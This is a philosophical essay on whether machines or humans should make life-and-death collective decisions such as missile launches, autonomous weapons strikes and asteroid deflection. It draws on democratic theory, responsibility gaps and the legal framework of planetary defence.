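The reasoning about parole decisions and police searches also applies to a launch decision. An officer with the power to decide whether missiles are coming might rank above the public, but a machine with that power does not. So on the question of rank, Kolodny's argument gives some support to using the machine.

Sparks and Jayaram accept that an automated system can pass on the will of its makers, as a bank's loan system passes on the interests of the bankers. For the same reason, the billionaire with a private rocket company would be no more acceptable if he programmed the rocket to launch itself. To keep a system from passing on its makers' will, Sparks and Jayaram want the people's representatives to introduce it, citizens to be able to contest its decisions, and its designers to have it consider only factors that everyone can accept.

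Pettit's theory is harder to reconcile with machine control, since any agent with enough power can dominate people. Sparks and Jayaram reply that automated systems have no will and so aren't agents. Whether that is right depends on what counts as an agent. In his recent paper, Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Some agents make new plans as they go, while others only choose from ready-made plans, like lifeguards with a drill for each kind of emergency. Pettit has people and groups in mind, but a launch machine with a set response to each kind of alert resembles the lifeguards. He also holds that an agent can dominate people only if it knows about its power, a condition that an advanced AI might meet but a simple alarm system does not. Rost applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence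 and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions.

Sparks and Jayaram end with a doubt about their own argument. They suspect that most people would be uneasy about a machine sentencing them to prison, even if the sentence were just. They think this is because an official who judges me is open to my blame and resentment in return, while a machine is not. In a caste system, too, the lower castes are not allowed to blame the upper ones. If being able to blame those who rule is part of being their equal, then getting rid of superiors is not enough for equality. They are unsure how serious this problem is, since being able to criticise a system might be enough. They also set aside the case of an advanced AI with something like a will.

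### Why knowing best may not be enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know these answers better than others do. Defenders of rule by experts usually conclude from these two claims that the people who know better should rule. Estlund calls this step the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor who rightly tells a neighbour to give up smoking has no authority to confiscate the cigarettes.

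David Estlund argues that nobody has authority over other people, or may force them to obey, without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view, which exclude crazy or vicious ones. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, explains that authority here means the power to create duties by giving commands. Reasonable people can doubt that the supposed experts know best, or suspect that whatever makes people experts also makes them biased. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applies this to rule by economists or college graduates. If some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups decide better, expertise doesn't give the groups authority over everyone. Democracy also has to produce fairly good decisions, but it doesn't require citizens to accept that some of them are wiser than the rest.

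The economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund's opponent in the debate, argues in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test is close to circular. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund admits that majorities boss people too, and says he has never denied that bosses can be legitimate. He has written elsewhere that democracy is "not freedom from subjection to others" but a particular pattern of subjection, in which each person is subject to the citizens as a whole.

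This answers the complaint that majorities give orders, but the charge of circularity is harder to answer because the result depends on who counts as qualified. If a person can reject every claim to expertise and still be qualified, expert rule fails almost by definition, but if nobody can, it may pass. Estlund therefore needs a standard of reasonableness that doesn't already assume democracy is right, and it isn't obvious that he has one.

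Other critics accept the test and argue that some kinds of expert rule pass it. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* suggests reducing the power of the ignorant instead of increasing the power of experts. It may be easier for everyone to agree on who knows nothing about a subject than on who knows it best. *Estlund on Epistocracy* also finds that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every kind of expert rule, but gives a different reason for caution. The available options may depend on who is choosing, and a mediocre choice from a good set of options can be better than the best choice from a poor one. For example, countries might lend their rockets and telescopes for asteroid defence if they have a vote on it, but withhold them from a council of experts that excludes them. This reason is entirely instrumental, so Arneson could accept it.

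Estlund's question applies to machines as well as to people, because a machine may be correct and still lack the authority to decide. Rost sees the same distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The court allowed judges to use COMPAS only with warnings about its limits, and only to inform a sentence, not to determine it. That works as long as judges can still think for themselves about the program's estimates. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will (2025)* raises the worry that nobody would feel qualified to resist a judgment regarded as superintelligent, so people would defer to it unconditionally even if it was officially only advice.

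But Estlund's test doesn't exclude machines from every decision. Once enough independent observatories have confirmed an asteroid's orbit, almost no reasonable person could reject the calculation, so a machine might settle whether the asteroid will hit. Reasonable people could still reject its choice of which country should bear the risk of a failed deflection. If only one procedure could save everybody, though, it is hard to see how a reasonable person could reject it.

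### When survival is at stake

In a 2022 article on climate change and authoritarianism, the political theorist Ross Mittiga argued that a government must be able to protect its citizens from grave threats to be legitimate at all. He calls this foundational legitimacy, and places democracy and individual rights under a further kind. A government can normally provide both safety and democracy, but the two may conflict in an emergency, and Mittiga thinks safety can then come first. He points to restrictions on movement and association during COVID-19, which many people accepted as legitimate. He does not welcome authoritarian rule, and says governments should act early on climate change so that they never need such powers.

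Someone could accept that safety is a precondition of legitimacy and still think that people have a right to a say. A government that protected everyone but ignored them all would meet that precondition, but it might meet no other requirement of legitimacy. Mittiga's argument justifies taking away people's say only if the danger is grave enough and no democratic government could deal with it. Whether that is true is a factual question that has to be argued separately for each danger. There is time for several elections if an asteroid is detected eight years ahead. A missile may give only a few minutes' warning, which is too little to consult anyone, but people had decades beforehand to agree on the rules.

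It is also unclear how strict safety's priority is. If safety always came first, Ana would be making a mistake in accepting two percentage points of extra risk to have a council decide. She could prefer the council only when it was at least as safe as the machine. But such a strict priority would also require people to give up every freedom that added any risk, and hardly anyone believes that. More plausibly, safety takes priority only up to some adequate level. People could then disagree about what level is adequate, and they would need a way to settle it.

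Emergency powers also tend to outlast emergencies. Rost gives the example of Roman dictators, whom the Senate could appoint in a crisis for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military threat in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because others could watch the dictator and punish him for staying on. When such checks weaken, emergency powers grow and persist, as they did in many states during the twentieth century. This is a worry about outcomes, so an instrumentalist should share it. It is more serious when the powers go to a machine that people can't switch off, since a time limit works only if somebody can enforce it.

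### Who decides which risks are worth taking

Researchers often define existential risks as risks of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a small and unrepresentative group has had too much influence over how these risks are defined. The most influential definitions, they say, assume that a good future is one with vast numbers of happy people, perhaps technologically enhanced and spread across space. One early definition counts failing to reach the highest possible level of technology as an existential catastrophe, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists,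 and they expect far fewer to hold the specific view behind these definitions.

The choice of definition affects policy. Someone who thinks that humanity's potential lies in advanced technology will see a slowdown in research as a risk, while others will see it as a precaution. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that preventing certain catastrophes might require surveilling everyone, everywhere. Cremer and Kemp reply that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, and that some people will find that risk acceptable and others appalling. They want wider public deliberation about which risks are worth taking.

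Their argument is strongest where values differ. They accept that almost everyone would want to avoid some futures, and give the example of an asteroid strike, which would close off many good futures. There is little need to ask the public whether to stop a large asteroid heading for the Earth, but more need to ask how much to spend on telescopes, or whether to build a deflection system that someone could use to push a harmless asteroid towards the Earth.

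It is less clear that Cremer and Kemp are defending an equal say for its own sake. They call it undemocratic to tie the subject to the beliefs of a powerful minority, but they also write that being representative doesn't make a view right, and that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which moral theory is true. Arneson could accept those last two points and conclude that wide consultation is a good way to avoid mistakes. Cremer and Kemp's case becomes an argument about process only if they also claim that people should have a say even when consulting them wouldn't make mistakes less likely.

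In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose a way to take these risks seriously without asking voters to adopt an unusual philosophy. They write for longtermists, who are particularly concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. Some longtermists argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent huge numbers of future people from existing. Shulman and Thornley reply that a government acting on this argument would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Most voters would reject such a policy because they care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

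The authors argue that governments can justify much more spending on prevention simply because it protects people now alive. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one of these catastrophes is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%.

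Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. They assume a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the nine billion people alive, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least five ninths of 1.85%, or roughly 1% per decade. For an American, that is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They call the estimates for AI the most speculative, and the others are uncertain too, but they think much lower figures would often be enough for their conclusion.

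They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to decide how much to spend on saving lives. They believe it would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy would, and they think longtermists should commit to staying within it in politics. Voters could still pay for more. If enough people wanted refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, governments should fund them, and longtermists are free to try to persuade people to want them.

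Shulman and Thornley write that democratic governments "cannot" use the longtermist argument to guide policy, because the resulting policy would be democratically unacceptable. This might mean that voters would throw out any government that tried it, or that a government would wrong its citizens by imposing it on them. An instrumentalist can accept the first reading. The second is close to what Estlund and Christiano believe. If a government could impose the policy secretly, or have a machine carry it out, so that voters never had a chance to stop it, only the second reading would still give a reason against it.

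## Whether it matters that a human decides

Suppose everyone on Earth had an equal vote, and a large majority voted to let machines handle all collective risks. Anyone who only wanted an equal say would have little to complain about, at least while people could still vote to take back control. Some people would object anyway, because they think a human should make certain decisions, no matter which human it is.

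Three cases help test their reasons. An autonomous weapon selects and kills an enemy soldier who is a lawful target. An automatic system deflects an asteroid without human approval. An officer must approve every plan a machine proposes, and always does so within seconds. If careful humans working without the machine would have made the same choice in each case, any objection must be about the process.

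Most arguments about whether it matters that a human decides come from the debate about weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that many people find the idea of machines killing human beings grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should make a significant moral difference whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

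### Bearing the moral weight

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a machine's decision can be an injustice even if human experts agree that it was right. She starts from what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are moral agents. When a decision deeply affects a person's life, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, Susienka thinks this respect requires someone to bear its moral weight. That means understanding what the decision will do to that particular person and endorsing it as their own judgment. She says AI systems can't do this because they have no emotions or self-consciousness and don't share human vulnerability. So a defendant sentenced by a machine doesn't get the respect he has a right to, even if a good judge would have given him the same sentence.

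Susienka also objects that AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them in a few ways. This objection seems less important, because a human doctor who tells a patient how long she is likely to live also relies on what happened to other patients. If the doctor can do something a machine can't, it is more likely to be understanding what the news means to the patient.

A more serious problem is that people often make grave decisions without feeling much of their weight. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of NATO pilots in the Kosovo war, who bombed the coordinates they were given from 15,000 feet and never saw the people below. He doubts they thought much about the value of human life. Similarly, a soldier who fires a mortar at an enemy position doesn't choose which of the people there will die. Leveringhaus concludes that either all these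 ways of killing threaten human dignity or none of them does.

Susienka could accept that the pilots also failed to show respect. But respect then depends on somebody taking the decision seriously, and a judge who is distracted while passing sentence fails the defendant too. Her argument therefore supports having a conscientious human decide, not just any human. She would probably agree, since she thinks something is wrong with people who are unmoved by such decisions.

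She limits the argument to people who already have duties to each other, such as doctors and patients, judges and defendants, or fellow citizens, and treats autonomous weapons as a separate subject. A soldier has no duty of care towards an enemy. But it is natural to extend the argument to autonomous weapons, because it would be odd if someone had to bear the weight of sending a person to prison but nobody had to bear the weight of a killing.

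This reasoning is much harder to extend to the asteroid system, which judges nobody when it pushes a rock away, so nobody is in the defendant's position. That changes if the system can only move the point of impact from one country to another. Some people would then die because of the decision, and they could reasonably want a person to face what it meant for them and take responsibility for it.

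### Someone to hold responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. It isn't an accident. The aircraft might have calculated, for example, that guarding the soldiers as prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Robert Sparrow asks who should stand trial when a machine does it, and argues roughly as follows:

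1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if nobody can fairly take responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers aren't responsible, because the system learns from experience and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.
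5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The premise that someone must be responsible rests on respect. Sparrow says that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. He also argues that a machine able to suffer enough for punishment to make sense would be a moral person, so armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in place of a human soldier.

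The premise about the commanding officer is the easiest to attack. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to blame. Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that this comparison undermines his argument. Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, an adult who lets a learner drive a car alone is responsible for what happens. Anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous weapon knows that it may do something unexpected, and chooses to expose other people to that risk.

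Sparrow worries that punishing officers for things they couldn't control would be unfair to them. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command offers a way to assign responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. That removes much of the unfairness, because the person has volunteered. But it may not give the relatives everything Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. A general who has volunteered can tell them who is responsible, but perhaps not why the machine targeted that particular man. Leveringhaus would answer that relatives often can't learn why a mortar shell killed someone either.

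Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), arguing that autonomous weapons, unlike accepted weapons, fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply of the same name in the same journal, calls this difference illusory, much as Leveringhaus does with dignity.

If the asteroid system works, nobody dies, so there is no death for anyone to be responsible for. If it fails, the better comparison is with a bridge, Simpson and Müller's example of how responsibility works in engineering. Suppose the public standard requires a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If it collapses because a driver takes a seven-ton truck across, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible. But if it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is responsible, because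 the money needed to make it strong enough would have done more good elsewhere.

Governments could set a similar standard for an asteroid system, and could then be responsible for setting it too low. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question about autonomous weapons is whether they distribute risks fairly, rather than whether someone is responsible for every death. Similarly, how fairly an asteroid deflection plan distributes risk seems to matter more than whether a human triggers it.

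### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser think something is wrong when an autonomous weapon kills, even if the target is legitimate and a general accepts responsibility. They argued in 2015 that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons, and that a machine can't do so because it doesn't act for moral reasons at all. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) explains that this idea comes from just war theory, which requires states to go to war with the right intention. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser extend this requirement to each soldier's actions on the battlefield.

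They ask readers to imagine a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against an invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he doesn't see the harm he does as a reason to stop. He obeys orders, kills only enemy combatants and uses no more force than the rules allow. They say that anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be equally uneasy about sending a machine.

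Part of the unease may come from suspecting that the sociopath will break the rules as soon as it suits him. That worry is about outcomes, so a test that holds outcomes equal has to suppose that he will always behave exactly like a good soldier. It isn't obvious how much unease would remain.

Dombrovszki objects that the argument also counts against driverless cars, which may have to choose whom to hit in an accident. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people build cars for peaceful purposes and that cars will rarely face such choices, but they are willing to accept that perhaps no autonomous system should make life-and-death decisions. Dombrovszki also suggests that in an army it may be enough for the commanders to have the right intentions.

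Another objection is that real soldiers often fail to act for the right reasons too. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that it is better to send a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons than soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This is plausible if acting for a bad reason is worse than acting for none. A guard who shoots a prisoner out of hatred seems to do him an extra wrong that a machine couldn't. If so, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have at most a reason to prefer soldiers who act for the right reasons over machines, not a reason to prefer the soldiers an army actually has.

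The requirement to act for the right reasons is also much less plausible for rescues than for killings. A lifeguard who saves a swimmer only for the pay has still done the right thing, and the swimmer has no complaint. Similarly, the people the asteroid system saves have no complaint about its motives.

Leveringhaus rejects the arguments from responsibility and dignity, but he thinks the power to refuse is lost when a machine kills. Soldiers ordered to shoot have often held their fire, sometimes out of pity for an enemy they had the right to kill. An unsupervised weapon attacks once it has selected its target. He thinks saving enough lives could outweigh this loss.

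When a machine replaces a soldier who might have shown mercy, much of the loss is in outcomes, because mercy saves lives. If the machine spared the same people for no reason, the outcome in the narrow sense would be the same, and only someone who valued the mercy itself would still see a loss. Mercy plays no part in deflecting an asteroid. Being able to call off a deflection is useful if the calculations turn out to be wrong, but that is also a matter of outcomes.

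### Surviving through our own efforts

Arguments about dignity, blame and motives mostly concern the people a decision harms, and pushing a rock away harms nobody. An argument about achievement concerns the people the machine saves. Its premise is that doing something difficult and worthwhile is good in itself, whatever the result. Few achievements could be more worthwhile than protecting the planet. But if a machine protects it before anyone notices, people survive without having achieved anything, just as someone lowered onto a summit by helicopter gets the same view as a climber without having climbed the mountain.

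Nyholm's example of the gymnast gives some support to the idea that doing things well has value of its own. He also cites the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who counts control over one's environment among ten capabilities that are good in themselves, though by control she means rights to political participation, work and property.

Susienka makes a related argument about citizens, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey. She thinks people flourish partly by taking effective responsibility for their society, and that they treat themselves as less than they are when they hand its most serious decisions to machines. A judge who always reached the same verdict as the machine would still have to confront what the law did to each defendant, and so might ask whether the law was good. If citizens stopped asking such questions and ended up with worse laws, that would be a bad outcome, but Susienka thinks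 losing this responsibility is also bad for the citizens themselves, however good their laws are. Unlike her argument about bearing the weight of a decision, this one applies to the asteroid case, because citizens share responsibility for protecting everyone from an impact.

One objection is that climbers mainly risk their own lives, while a government that switched off a reliable asteroid system so that its engineers could have the achievement would be risking everyone's. An equal-outcome test removes the extra risk by assuming that the engineers are as reliable as the machine, but it also removes some of the achievement. A rescue is a great achievement partly because people would have died without it, so deflecting the asteroid by hand starts to look like a sport if an equally reliable machine is standing by.

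Another difficulty is that hardly anyone would take part. For everyone else, the choice is between being saved by a machine and being saved by a team of strangers. They might be proud of the strangers, as fans are of a football team, but they could also be proud that people had built the machine.

Nyholm suggests that people sometimes act through AI systems, because the systems' goals are really human goals. Control over such a system would then be a form of self-control, which he thinks may be good in itself. Such control can be exercised by groups, such as the staff of a hospital, as well as by individuals. In this sense humanity might deflect the asteroid through its automatic system.

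Whether that is true depends on how much control people keep over the system. Nyholm distinguishes several aspects of control, including whether a system does what people want and whether they understand it, can monitor it, and can intervene or stop it. The asteroid system does what nearly everyone wants, and engineers understand how it works, but nobody was watching when it acted. The achievement belongs to humanity less than if a crew had flown the mission, but more than if friendly aliens had stepped in.

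Nyholm also warns that more control is not always better. People can be too attached to it, which is why "control freak" is an insult, and direct control can be dangerous. He uses Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order, so that a passenger who tells it to stop on a highway causes a crash. Nyholm also argues that it is bad to control other people. Controlling a rock wrongs nobody, but if one country owns the asteroid system, its control over where rocks go is also power over everyone who might be underneath, so for the other countries it is not self-control. The soldier whom the weapon targets has even less reason to value human control for its own sake, since for him it only means that another person has the power to kill him.

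### When there is no right answer

People might also want to make a decision themselves because there is no right answer for a machine to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that many important choices are like this, and *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski 2023) applies her view to AI. Suppose someone must choose between a secure job as an accountant and a more satisfying but insecure one as a musician. Neither seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because then an extra $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, and it doesn't.

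Chang calls such options "on a par". More information won't settle the choice, so the person has to commit to being someone who puts security first, or someone who puts music first. The commitment gives them a reason they didn't have before. A machine could easily pick one of the jobs, but Kozlovski argues that a person who let it choose would give up the power to shape who they are.

A sceptic can reply that the $500 test shows only that the person is unsure. Someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is taller will still be unsure after learning that one is a metre taller than they thought, yet there is a fact about which is taller. Chang's defenders would say that the choice between the two jobs differs from the mountain case because the doubt can remain even when the person knows everything relevant about both jobs. If so, the sums for Ana and Ben were too simple, because they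 gave every outcome a number on a single scale.

Kozlovski thinks societies face hard choices too, such as whether to prioritize the people who are worst off or those who would benefit most. Commitment is more problematic for societies, because a majority's commitment also binds the people who voted against it. If a president commits alone, it is hard to see why that should count as the world's commitment.

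Deflecting a large asteroid is clearly better than letting it hit, so the choice isn't hard in Chang's sense. How much to spend on telescopes and which country should bear the risk of a failed deflection may be hard choices. But people could make those choices years in advance and let the machine carry them out, so even if the argument is sound, it doesn't require a human to give the final order. The argument is stronger against the weapon, because whether to spare a particular soldier may depend on things that nobody can know until the weapon has found him.

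John Tasioulas, a philosopher who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, draws broader conclusions from the idea that there are many different values. He rejects the kind of utilitarianism that aims only to satisfy people's preferences. He holds that procedures matter as well as outcomes, and that taking part in decisions, individually and with others, is central to human well-being and morality. If that is right, a machine that gives people the best answer can't replace working it out together, because people also have reason to want a part in the decision.

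Ben could count participation as part of the outcome, as he could with Rawls's self-realisation, and find that it matters very little compared with eight billion lives. Tasioulas doesn't have to accept that all values can be measured on one scale. But because people must be alive to participate, he then needs another way to explain when survival comes first.

His argument applies to asteroids as well as to weapons, because people can deliberate about a threat whether or not anyone is a target. But it doesn't support letting just any human decide. If a president or a billionaire decides alone, almost everyone else takes part as little as they would if a machine decided. In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas repeats the saying that experts should be "on tap, not on top", and objects to letting an unaccountable elite filter the options before the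 public sees them. The same objection would apply to a vote on a single plan that a machine had selected.

### The human who merely approves

Many people would like to compromise by letting the machine propose and a human approve, so that, strictly speaking, a human decides. Susienka doubts that this is enough, and quotes a report for the Council of Europe in which Karen Yeung warns that human supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who always approves would give Sparrow someone to hold responsible, but punishing that officer would be unfair.

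Sparrow expects human approval to avoid his problem only for a while, because armies will want to drop it when it makes their weapons too slow or when an enemy can jam the radio links it depends on. He also points out that a human can make the final decision and still rely on the machine for everything that matters. A fighter pilot may see only icons that a computer has labelled as friends or enemies. If the labels are wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is to blame for the deaths.

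Human approval may not improve the outcome either. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) reviews several experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from an AI that was right 86% of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with it. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates with the help of an AI. Those with the more accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those with the less accurate one. Judging reviews and job candidates is very different from approving military targets, and officers have training. But the results suggest that people who check a machine's work can wrongly overrule it or stop paying attention.

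The arguments for having a human decide also give little support to having a human merely approve. The officer could in principle bear the weight of each decision, but not in a few seconds. The officer approves a target because the machine recommended it. That can be a good reason, as it is for a patient who follows a doctor's advice, but an officer who would approve any target isn't responding to anything about the person who will die. And if the machine shows only one option, the officer isn't committing to one of several options that are on a par. In Nyholm's terms, the officer can intervene but doesn't understand enough to know when they should.

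Buijsman recommends using AI to support human decisions rather than reducing people to checking its output. He wants people to be able to explain the final decision without referring to a system that nobody understands. This is easier for asteroids than for weapons. A machine could calculate an asteroid's orbit and estimate how likely each deflection plan is to fail, and governments could then spend months comparing the plans and explain why they chose one. An officer with seconds to approve a target has no time for such a comparison.

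It can be hard to tell whether someone is deciding or merely approving. If a machine proposes only good plans, a conscientious officer and a careless one will both approve every plan. They would respond differently to a bad plan, but the better the machine is, the fewer chances there are to see this. Supervisors could occasionally include a bad plan to see whether the officer refuses it.

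## Who decides on asteroid defence

Asteroid defence should be a good place to look for people who value process in its own right, because almost nobody wants an asteroid to hit the Earth. If two people both want a miss and still argue about who should order the deflection, a difference in goals can't explain the argument. In contrast, people who argue about who may order a nuclear launch often disagree about whether anyone should launch at all, so they may just want whichever decision-maker is most likely to do what they would do. An equal-outcome test should therefore be easier to set up for asteroid defence than for nuclear launches.

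People might still disagree about who is more likely to succeed. Some deflections could also spare one country by endangering another, so people wouldn't all want the same thing.

### Who would decide today

Two international bodies deal with asteroid threats. The International Asteroid Warning Network consists of observatories and other organisations that look for asteroids, work out their orbits and warn governments. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, or SMPAG, brings space agencies together to plan possible missions. *Security, Policy and Legal Challenges of Planetary Defense* (Johnson, 2025) stresses that both bodies only coordinate and advise. Taking part in SMPAG is voluntary, its recommendations are not binding, and it meets twice a year for a few days. According to *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* (Byers, Boley and Hook, 2023), SMPAG also works by consensus, so a single member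 could block a recommendation to governments.

The UN Security Council comes closest to having the authority to order a deflection. It can declare an asteroid a threat to international peace and security, take charge of the response and give orders that bind every UN member. It can also act quickly. Byers and colleagues point out that it passed a resolution the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that 16 days later it ordered all states to stop the financing of terrorism. But 178 of the UN's 193 member states have no seat on the Council, and China, France, Russia, the UK and the US can each veto its decisions. All 193 states have an equal vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but its resolutions aren't binding.

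SMPAG asked a group of legal and technical experts what international law has to say about all this. The experts call many of their conclusions tentative, because states have hardly ever faced these questions. SMPAG (2021) summarises their main findings:

- A state should protect its own people as far as its means allow, but it has no duty to help other states in any particular way.
- The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members to set off nuclear explosions in space for any purpose, including deflecting an asteroid.
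- A state that breaks this rule may have an excuse if the explosion was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger and did not seriously harm other states' essential interests. The Security Council could also authorise the explosion.
- A state that consents to an unlawful mission gives up its right to complain about it. States that object or stay silent keep that right.
- If a spacecraft diverts an asteroid from one country onto another, the state that launched it would ordinarily have to pay for the damage, even if it took every reasonable precaution.
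- A private company may carry out a mission, but its government must authorise and supervise it.

So the billionaire with a private rocket company would need permission, but only from his own government.

The rule about consent gives process some weight in law, because the same explosion, with the same effects, can wrong a country that objected but not one that agreed. Lawmakers may still value consent only for its outcomes, since requiring it also tends to protect countries from missions that would harm them.

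Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin question these findings in *Enabling planetary defense*. They suggest that the test ban was meant to protect the human environment and might not cover an explosion in deep space. They also think it is unclear whether the liability rules apply to asteroids. If the rules do apply, they discourage governments from acting, because a state might owe large damages for a failed attempt to help but would owe nothing for not trying.

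### What 2024 YR4 exposed

In December 2024 astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. On 27 January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. Two days later the warning network sent the UN its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The probability peaked at 3.1% before astronomers ruled out an impact in February 2025. Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* compares the energy of such an impact to that of several atomic bombs, enough to devastate a city.

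It is normal for the odds of an impact to rise before they fall to zero. Each new measurement narrows the range of paths the asteroid might take. As long as the Earth is within that range, it takes up a growing share, so the odds rise until a measurement rules out an impact.

The asteroid then had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled that out too, and NASA now expects it to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon on 22 December 2032.

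Both international bodies responded during the scare, but Kendal and colleagues say the public saw only "the activation of a plan to make a plan". Several countries have relevant technology, but none has a clear mandate to use it, and nobody had settled what approval a mission would need. SMPAG has noted that no nation seems willing to take on the responsibility. Governments do not seem to be competing for the right to decide. Perhaps they don't value it much, or perhaps the consequences of a failed mission deter them.

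The episode also shows a problem with the rule suggested earlier, under which people vote to deflect anything with more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth and a machine carries out the rule. The machine would have ordered a mission against 2024 YR4 in January 2025, weeks before astronomers found that the asteroid would miss. Under a better rule, the machine would wait for more measurements while there was time. But waiting has drawbacks too, because an asteroid usually needs a smaller push if the push comes early, and an early mission leaves time for another attempt if it fails.

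Johnson expects governments to be torn between waiting for more data and doing something bold at once, to satisfy the public and to feel some control over the situation. Two people who both want the asteroid to miss might want different people in charge, because one would launch a mission at a 1% chance of impact and the other would wait until the chance reached 10%. They disagree about how much to spend, and how much risk to accept, to prevent an impact that may never happen.

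### When a deflection moves the danger

Most dangerous asteroids threaten only part of the Earth. Before astronomers know exactly where one will land, they can usually identify a risk corridor, a strip of the Earth's surface that may cross several countries. The corridor for 2024 YR4 at first included parts of India.

A deflection can move the impact point along this corridor. Byers and Boley (2023) explain in *Planetary Defence* that the most effective way to deflect an asteroid is to speed it up or slow it down very slightly. Over several years, this changes when the asteroid reaches the Earth's orbit, so that the Earth is no longer in the way. If the push is too weak, the asteroid still hits the Earth, but somewhere else.

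Experts rehearse such decisions with imaginary asteroids at the Planetary Defense Conference. Byers and colleagues point out that in the 2023 exercise, pushing the asteroid east was the shortest way to make it miss, but a push that fell short could have dropped it on south-eastern Africa. Pushing it west meant moving it more than twice as far, over the Atlantic, the south-central United States and north-western Mexico, but fewer people lived under that path. Byers and colleagues compare the choice to the trolley problem, which asks whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. In the asteroid case, the United States might be the country that decides, and pushing west could put some of its own citizens at risk.

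A made-up example shows what the countries would argue about. Suppose an asteroid will hit country A and kill a million people unless it is deflected. An eastward push has a 90% chance of making it miss the Earth, a 2% chance of having no effect, and an 8% chance of falling short, in which case the asteroid kills two million people in country B instead. A westward push is harder and has a 25% chance of having no effect, but if it falls short, the asteroid lands harmlessly in the ocean.

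The expected deaths in B from an eastward push are 8% of two million, or 160,000. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Plan | Expected deaths in A | Expected deaths in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Push east | 20,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 |
| Push west | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 |

Pushing east gives the lowest total, but it takes B from no risk at all to an 8% chance of catastrophe.

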